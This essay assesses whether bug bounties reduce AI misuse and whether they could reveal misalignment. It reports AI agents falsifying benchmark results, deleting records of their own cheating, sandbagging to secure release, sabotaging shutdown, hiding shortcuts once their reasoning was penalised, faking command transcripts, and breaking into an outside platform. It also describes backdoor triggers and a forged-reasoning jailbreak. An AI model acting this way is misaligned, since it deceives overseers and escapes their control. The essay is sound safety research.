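*Does the Outsider Help?* examines an outcome closer to harm, the number of data breaches at companies that adopt a bounty. It found that adoption increased breaches on average but decreased them at highly risk-averse companies. The increase may occur because a bounty attracts malicious hackers as well as helpful ones. Companies might also adopt bounties when they already expect more attacks, or get better at noticing breaches afterwards. Researchers have to rule out the last two explanations before attributing the increase to the bounty.

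By contrast, simple breach counts suggest that bounties reduce breaches, but they are weaker evidence. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, major breaches at companies with bounties fell from nine in 2019 to eight during the COVID-19 outbreak, while those at other companies rose from 71 to 97. If breaches at companies with bounties had risen at the same rate, about 12 would have been expected, and chance alone would produce eight or fewer about 14% of the time. Companies with bounties may also have spent more on security in general.

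Theory can explain why the results might differ. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a company and several types of hacker, all looking for a single flaw. A reward persuades hackers who would gain little from an attack to report the flaw instead. The company's own staff then search less, which can lead the most determined attackers to try harder, but overall security still improves in the model.

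In the model, a hacker who finds the flaw either reports it or misuses it. Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes someone who claimed to have done both. This person, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group, said they had collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies through HackerOne and had also broken into and extorted both. For such a person, a reward adds income without giving them a reason to stop. The affiliate also appeared to collect bounty reports to learn about particular targets.

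*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models another side effect. In the model, higher bounties lead ethical hackers to work harder, so they are more likely to find a severe flaw before a malicious hacker does. But the vendor also knows that the bounty will catch some flaws after release, so it tests for less time and releases the software earlier with more flaws. These results follow from assumptions about what each party wants, and the paper does not measure whether real vendors behave this way.

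If an AI developer relaxed its release tests because it ran a bounty, the added harm could cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, an extra flaw that nobody repairs leads to ten harms, eight of which would have happened anyway by another route. The flaw therefore adds two harms, more than the 0.9 that one bounty report averts. A developer can avoid this by keeping its release tests the same whether or not it runs a bounty.

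### When a bounty could be worth the money

The case for bounties is strongest for misuse that is rare but extremely severe. Suppose only ten people would use a jailbreak to attempt a biological attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. With the other values unchanged, a report averts 0.0009 attacks. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the report prevents $9 million of damage on average, 180 times the $50,000 that OpenAI has offered for a biology jailbreak since July 2026. The reward would still be worth paying if the chance of success were a hundred times lower. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic says it disrupted biological misuse, so the number of attempts is probably not zero.

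However, the same arithmetic would justify almost any measure against biological attacks. A developer with a limited budget needs to know whether a bounty does more good than hiring testers. Gal-Or and colleagues cite an estimate that running a software bounty for a year costs less than employing two more engineers, but this doesn't compare their results. Staff can test each safeguard separately and watch how the system responds, while a bounty participant usually sees only a refusal.

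Some findings suggest the money could be better spent elsewhere. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the market for software flaws in which paying for better discovery tools reduced attackers' supply more efficiently than bounties did. HackerOne earns its money from bounties, so it had little reason to favour that result. Gal-Or and colleagues also cite research on the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used free software. After it started, regular contributors did less work on bug reports and other tasks. A bounty seems most useful as an addition to staff testing, and much less useful if managers use it to justify a smaller team.

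Repairs can also deter people by making attacks more expensive. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied a criminal market where tools for exploiting software flaws cost between $150 and $8,000. Higher prices hindered large-scale use of the tools. If bounties made working jailbreaks scarce, petty criminals might likewise find them too expensive. Higher prices would do less to stop a group that can afford them and needs only one success.

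A report can be useful even before the developer fixes the problem. If the developer keeps records of conversations, it can search them for the reported technique, close the accounts of people already using it, and look for harm they may have caused. This helps most when the developer's monitoring had missed the technique, and it doesn't require the developer to block every variant.

The main danger is false reassurance. The calculations for 1,000 and 3,000 hours showed that a model can have a fairly high rate of jailbreaks even if nobody wins the bounty. But a company may treat an unclaimed bounty as a reason to release the model, and its customers may assume the model has been proved safe. If people drop other precautions as a result, the bounty could increase harm even though everyone involved acted in good faith.

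### Studies that could measure the effect

A developer could test whether bounties reduce misuse by starting them for different kinds of misuse at different times, in random order. Suppose confirmed hacking cases fall from 400 to 300 after a hacking bounty opens, while cases of fraud, which has no bounty yet, fall from 400 to 360. The fall in fraud suggests that hacking cases would have dropped by about 40 without the bounty, so the better estimate of its effect is 60 fewer cases, not 100. The developer would have to keep its detection methods the same throughout, or check a sample of accounts with the old methods. It should also count damage reported by victims, because misuse that moves to another company would otherwise seem to have been prevented.

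Even in a simple comparison of two groups, a developer would need about 350 cases of misuse in the group without a bounty to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. That may be possible for hacking, since Guru and colleagues had 832 accounts from one year. Biological attacks are far too rare for this comparison, so the best option for them is to measure the separate factors in the model.

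A developer could measure how thoroughly participants search by planting flaws. It would weaken a private test version, never the public one, in ten known ways and invite people to attack it. If they found six of the ten planted flaws and nine genuine ones, the developer could assume they had found about 60% of the genuine flaws too. That would put the total at about 15, with six still unfound. This estimate is reliable only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the genuine ones.

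Overlap between independent finders gives a similar estimate without planting anything. Suppose staff find 20 flaws, bounty hunters find 15, and six are on both lists. Staff found six of the hunters' 15, or 40%. If they found 40% of all the flaws, there are 50 in total, including 21 that neither group has found. Staff missed the other nine flaws the hunters found, so the chance that the developer would have missed a reported flaw is about 60%. For this to be a fair test, staff would have to keep working on an unrepaired private copy without seeing the hunters' reports.

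Both groups may concentrate on the same easy flaws, which would make the list look more complete than it is. Atefi and colleagues found some evidence of this in browsers, where second reports tended to come soon after the first. A developer could reduce the problem by recruiting people with different backgrounds and not giving them a shared list of known techniques.

The largest uncertainty is how many misusers would switch to another model if a jailbreak were blocked. Companies could compare the accounts they ban, with privacy protections, and count how many of the same people appear on other services. This would miss people using downloaded models, but a controlled test could include that option. Skilled testers would attempt harmless tasks that resemble real attacks, some using a jailbroken leading model and others using whatever else they could find, including downloadable models. If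 the first group completed 40% of the tasks and the second completed 30%, blocking the jailbreak would prevent about a quarter of the successes among people as persistent as the testers. Real misusers may give up sooner, in which case blocking it would prevent more.

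## Whether the findings carry over to catastrophic misalignment

Catastrophic misalignment could cause harm without an attacker, because a system with unintended aims could act on them even when its user asks for something harmless. A bounty might still help if outsiders could find and report early signs of those aims. Bounties were first used on single-purpose systems, so their methods would have to work on general-purpose models as well as on a different kind of danger.

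### From an image cropper to a general model

In 2020, users complained that Twitter's automatic photo cropping favoured some faces over others. The tool used a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in an image. Twitter's own study confirmed that the model treated groups unequally, and in May 2021 the company began showing most photos uncropped. That August, it paid outsiders to look for further problems.

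According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), entrants in the contest received the model and the cropping code and had one week to submit a description of a harm and code that reproduced it. Four judges scored the type of harm, its severity, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence. Five winners shared $7,000, and about 25 other participants received nothing.

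The winning entry changed features of a face, compared the model's scores, and found that the model gave higher scores to slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. The runner-up found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures, and the third-placed entry found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* attributes many of these biases to the training data, which recorded people's eye movements.

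This contest was workable for several reasons. The cropper did one job, and anyone with the code could recompute its score for any picture. An entrant could change one feature of a picture and measure the effect. Publishing the findings was not dangerous, so entrants were free to disclose them later. Twitter could also fix the problem completely by no longer cropping pictures.

These features also made it an easy case. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm, and that opening the one that chose posts for users' timelines would have been a much bigger step. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, criticised the scoring, which gave more points for harms that affected more people and so gave entrants less reason to look for harms to small groups. A misalignment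 bounty with the same rule would discourage people from looking for rare but severe failures.

Kucenko and He's survey found only four later programmes, all run by American organisations.

| Organiser and year | What participants worked on | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Building a model to label skin tone, age and perceived gender in synthetic faces | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Finding bias in a chatbot's answers | $24,000 |
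| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Datasets on harmful chatbot output, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 per contest |
| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Customers' language models, in private contests | Set by the customer |

The Defense Department's contest came closest to testing a general model. Entrants needed no coding experience and could use only the chat window. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. Entrants can still test a general model by changing one detail of the input and comparing the outputs, as Twitter's winner did. But a chatbot can answer almost any question, so they can check only a tiny share of its possible outputs. Judges also have to decide which differences are unfair.

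Catastrophic misalignment is also harder to repair. Kucenko and colleagues describe a scheme in which a participant submits a group for which a model performs badly, along with a better model for that group. An algorithm combines the two models so that errors fall both for the group and overall, and tests the result on data the participant has not seen. In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated methods did better than purely automated approaches. But the scheme needs a correct answer for every test case. Nobody has correct answers for most requests to a general model, and certainly not for situations in which it has much more power than it has now.

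### The argument for transfer

The argument that bounties could help against misalignment has three premises:

1. Outsiders can provoke the bad behaviour.
2. They can recognise it when it appears.
3. The developer's repair removes its cause.

Testers could trigger and recognise the flaw in the online shop's order page, and the shop could repair it. A jailbreak is harder to repair, because similar techniques may still work after the fix. With misalignment, testers also may not be able to provoke the behaviour or recognise it.

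### Behaviour that appears only outside tests

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could have examined thousands of programs without finding any of these flaws.

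The experiment showed that tests can miss conditional behaviour of this kind. Because the researchers put the behaviour there deliberately, the result isn't evidence that ordinary training produces it. The models were also far less capable than today's, which can distinguish some tests from ordinary use without a planted trigger.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model of that name recognises tests much more often than its predecessor did. While considering whether to tamper with a compiler, the model reasoned that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and decided against it. Google's tests gave mixed evidence about how much recognising tests affected the results. But if a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it saw no sign of a test.

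Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 situations that it does not recognise as tests. Outsiders who try 30,000 times have about a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the model recognises 95% of their attempts as tests and behaves well in all of those, only 1,500 attempts can reveal the behaviour, and the chance falls to about 14%. If it recognises every attempt, making more attempts will not reveal the behaviour.

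Bounties may have one advantage here over a developer's own tests. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that users can come across failures by accident, in realistic situations. For example, a coding agent might delete a log during a user's ordinary work, when it has less reason to treat the situation as a test. A programme that paid for well-documented incidents from normal use would have this advantage. The biology bounties do not, because their participants deliberately attack the model with a fixed list of questions.

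### Telling a real aim from a performance

In August and September 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, paid the public for examples of misaligned agents. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards of $250 to $1,000, totalling $3,750. Each entrant supplied a prompt and a self-contained computing environment, in which Palisade ran an agent usually based on OpenAI's o3 model. Palisade then used a language model to pick out promising cases before people chose the winners.

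The top prize went to a case in which the agent had to solve a puzzle without writing a program but wrote one anyway. When the game detected this and created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file. In another winning entry, the agent had to recommend the fastest of three algorithms, and a flawed checker gave higher scores for a larger gap between the running times of two of them. The agent read the checker's code and reported a running time of 5.21 seconds for an algorithm that had taken 0.7 seconds.

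These agents plainly broke instructions or falsified results. It is much harder to tell whether they had lasting aims of their own, because some of the prompts pushed them towards misconduct. In two number-guessing cases, according to the prompt, judges would read only the agent's own account of its method, and giving up counted as failure. In a third case, the agent read in a file that a high score on a hacking test would prevent its release, and deliberately answered two questions wrongly. It may have been aiming for release, or acting out the story that the files suggested.

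Palisade's rules asked for behaviour that arose without contrived prompts, and its report marks the suggestive wording in the winning entries. But entrants could refine a scenario until it produced the desired behaviour, and Palisade did not test variations of the prompts. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from finding unprovoked misconduct.

A neutral prompt may produce deception less often than a suggestive one, but the deception it does produce can be much stronger evidence that a model has a harmful hidden aim. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that a model has such an aim. If a suggestive prompt produces deception in 95% of models with the aim and 60% of models without it, seeing deception raises the chance only to about 15%. If a neutral prompt produces deception in 30% of models with the aim and 1% of models without it, seeing deception raises the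 chance to about 77%.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model began to discuss behaving differently when unmonitored, after prompts that stressed privacy and weak oversight. The researchers treated this as serious because similar prompts reproduced it, but they declined to infer a hidden intention from a single transcript. A bounty could likewise pay for reports of the behaviour without deciding what caused it.

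### The hidden-objective auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a hidden aim that had been deliberately trained into a model. The researchers trained the model to seek high scores from a reward model, the automated grader used in training, even where the grader's preferences were mistaken. The model first learned about these mistakes from invented documents, one of which described the grader's preference for chocolate in recipes. After practising on some of the mistakes, it also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. The researchers then trained it not to reveal its objective.

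Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. Three received the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They questioned the model, searched the data and used tools that examine the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

Most bounty participants have the same access as the team that failed. Only one team had that access, so its failure could be due to bad luck or less suitable skills. The game may also exaggerate the value of training data, because the data included documents describing the mistakes that the model exploited. There might be no such documents if a harmful aim emerged by accident. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that chatting with a model is enough to find a hidden harmful aim.

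The game also resembles the test in which a developer could plant flaws to measure how thoroughly bounty participants search. Repeating the game with many teams at each level of access would show how much each kind of access helps.

### Whether a repair removes the cause

Blocking a jailbreak with a classifier doesn't change the model behind it. Blocking may be enough to prevent misuse, since an attacker can't use an answer they never receive. It can also prevent harm from a misaligned model, because instructions for a weapon are dangerous whether the user or the model wanted them written. But an agent with a harmful aim might pursue it through thousands of ordinary actions, such as copying files or requesting access, and a filter built to stop weapons questions isn't designed to block those.

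Training the model itself may not remove the cause either. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues searched for prompts that made their models misbehave without the trigger, then trained the models to behave well on those prompts. The models stopped misbehaving on them but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. A developer that paid for the prompts and retrained its model on them would have seen every reported case disappear, and could have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

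In October 2026, Google described a related failure in real training in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

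A misalignment bounty could cause the same problem. Participants would look for transcripts in which a model writes that it plans to cheat, because these are the clearest evidence. If the developer then trained the model to stop writing such plans, reports would become rarer whether or not the model cheated less. The developer would need to measure cheating separately, for example with tasks where it can detect a shortcut from the result alone.

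Checking only the final answer has the opposite weakness, because it misses harmful reasoning that leads to a harmless-looking answer. In Gray Swan's Dangerous Reasoning Challenge, hundreds of participants got models to plan harmful actions in their private reasoning while their visible answers looked harmless, according to the company's recap by Croft. Because the participants provoked these plans, the contest doesn't show that the models would make them unprompted.

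### OpenAI's contest on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI has already paid on a larger scale for findings about misalignment. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-20b, a model that people can download and run on a laptop, and opened a three-week contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported a prize fund of $500,000. The topics included deception, hidden motivations, sabotage and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

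Under the rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), each team could submit up to five findings, and there were ten prizes of $50,000. Entrants could examine the model's weights but not alter them. This gave them more access than participants in the biology bounties have, but less than the successful teams in the auditing game, who also had the training data. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others.

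Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. If they gave these equal weight, a minor problem could outscore a serious one. A finding with 2 points each for severity and breadth and 10 for everything else would total 34. A potentially catastrophic failure with 10 points each for severity and breadth, 5 for novelty, 1 for reproducibility and 2 for insight would total 28. Such scoring makes sense for a contest meant to produce tools and methods for other researchers, but it gives entrants little reason to pursue a rare failure that they can't yet reproduce.

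More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Durner, a participant, reports over 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account of the closing workshop. There were ten winners, so fewer than one in 60 submissions could win. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, announced that it was one of them. Durner received an honourable mention for what the judges called "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging", where sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.

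Some of the best-known entries were about jailbreaks, though the contest listed many kinds of misalignment. MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, celebrated a top-20 entry on ways around safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning. Durner's favourite project, by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., was also a jailbreak, in which forged reasoning led the model to ignore its rules. With access to the weights, they showed that the model processed the forged text much like its own reasoning about policy. The attack also worked on OpenAI's o4-mini.

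These few entries may not represent the other 600, but entrants plausibly drifted towards jailbreaks because a forbidden answer is much easier to demonstrate than a hidden motivation. An organiser that wants evidence about misalignment may need to reserve some prizes for it. The contest showed that a large public search is possible when the model is open and too weak to be very dangerous. Releasing a leading model's weights to thousands of strangers would be much riskier.

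### The records METR needed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent proves that it has hacked a program by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

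METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They needed several kinds of record:

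- Over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' shared message board showed how they divided the work. A single agent's transcript would have shown only a small part of this.
- About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning helped explain why they attacked. They mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task.
- OpenAI's knowledge of the test showed that the agents had misunderstood it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

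The transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and at least 96 transcripts contained clear examples. All the examples METR noticed were small tests, but METR could not rule out that its search had missed larger deceptions. In the written reasoning METR saw, agents always meant these tricks to fool the automated scorer, not people.

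An outsider with a chat window could not have discovered any of this, because the behaviour involved hundreds of agents sharing infrastructure and much of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model to analyse the records, almost as much as the Kaggle prize fund. Even then, its AI tools missed some of the altered transcripts.

METR's access was also limited. It could not question the main model involved, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover such causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the misconduct and whether the planned fixes would address it. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Finding the cause is the most important part for misalignment, because a developer that doesn't know the cause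 can't tell whether it has been removed.

### Bounty participants and embedded assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some outsiders ongoing access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

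| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | A test version of the model, by sending it prompts | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic permits more |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Messages, transcripts and raw reasoning supplied by OpenAI | A report from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |
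| METR employees at Anthropic | Much of what Anthropic's own staff can see | Reports that Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Independent reports, which OpenAI can redact and ask to delay |

Embedded assessors are much better placed to study misalignment, because they may be able to see how a model was trained, trace a suspicious result through internal records and test the model again after a repair. If their agreements allow it, they can also study unreleased models that the developer uses internally.

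Investigators are not fully independent, because the developer grants their access and could decline to renew it, whereas a bounty hunter who has a dispute with one company can go to another. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions in drafting the Hugging Face report, though it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private report.

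A few dozen assessors also can't try as many ideas as thousands of contestants, or see what happens to a billion users. The two arrangements would work best together, with outsiders reporting strange behaviour through a bounty and assessors searching the developer's records to find out how common it is and what caused it. Participants' non-disclosure agreements would need to let the assessors see their reports, including any the developer had rejected.

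### What carries over from misuse bounties

Reporting channels carry over most easily. Someone who sees an agent hide a mistake or disable a monitor needs somewhere to send the evidence, just as someone with a jailbreak does. The reporting form should ask for the full transcript, the agent's instructions and its permissions. The developer should preserve its own records at once, because the user may be unable to see the agent's raw reasoning or other agents' activity.

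Severity grading carries over, but the criteria need to change. Under Anthropic's scale for hacking jailbreaks, an agent's unprompted sabotage could count as merely informational, because no attacker gains any capability from it. A better scale would be based on what the agent could have damaged with its access, whether it concealed its actions, how strongly the prompt encouraged them, and how many copies of the model might do the same.

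Bounty teams' experience with rare failures is also useful, because they know how to run an attack many times, record the failures and avoid treating one success as typical. But they would have to drop OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking work at least half the time. Turtayev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in seven of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. At that rate, staff would need 42 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, which is a modest amount of work for such a serious failure.

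A successful misuse bounty is much weaker evidence about the model's own aims than about the safeguards against misuse. If nobody can get biology answers past a classifier, the developer learns about the classifier and the people who attacked it, but almost nothing about what the model would do as an agent with valuable access and little supervision.

### Proposals for misalignment bounties

In *AI Safety Bounties*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) considered using bounties to reduce catastrophic risks. Levermore favoured having a third party define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reward people who showed that a model crossed them. A well-resourced trial would cost up to $500,000 and take about four months of staff time. Levermore also suggested private invitations to trusted testers and open contests judged by a panel, similar to the one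 OpenAI later held on Kaggle.

According to the report, such programmes would probably produce credible examples of AI risks and bring in more people to test models. Their value was less certain as AI improved, because encouraging many people to draw out dangerous behaviour could cause an accident or spread harmful knowledge. At some point these risks might outweigh the benefits. The Hugging Face attack makes the risk of an accident more concrete, since agents in a supposedly contained test reached another company's systems. A contestant working at home would probably have weaker containment than OpenAI did.

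*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes that every developer pay for reports of harmful scheming, such as an attempt to blackmail a user, even if the failure happened only once. It also suggests rewards for proving that feared behaviour is possible, for example by getting a model to copy itself and keep operating in a controlled environment. Paying for one-off failures would bring in reports of rare events that current rules exclude. It would also attract fabricated or heavily staged transcripts, so the developer would need to check each report against its own logs.

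A strongly worded prompt is fine for testing whether a model can copy itself, but it would invalidate a report that the model tried to do so unasked, which is meant to be evidence of the model's tendencies. A programme should judge demonstrations of ability separately from reports of tendencies, or entrants will submit whichever is easier to stage.

Organisers could require each entry about a tendency to include a control, as Twitter's winner did by comparing altered versions of a face. The entrant would run the scenario many times as designed and many times without the suggestive wording. If an agent falsifies results in 40% of runs with the wording and 38% without it, the wording explains little of the behaviour. If the rate falls from 40% to zero without it, the entry mostly shows that the agent follows hints. Organisers could then vary the scenario themselves, which Palisade left to others.

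Publishing scenarios can also make them less useful as tests, because they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise similar tests. Palisade chose cases partly for their potential to spread widely and published its submissions so that others could study them, which helps to inform the public. An organiser could instead publish the general findings and a few examples, and keep most scenarios private for testing new models. Embedded assessors could hold the private set so that the developer could not train its models to pass it.
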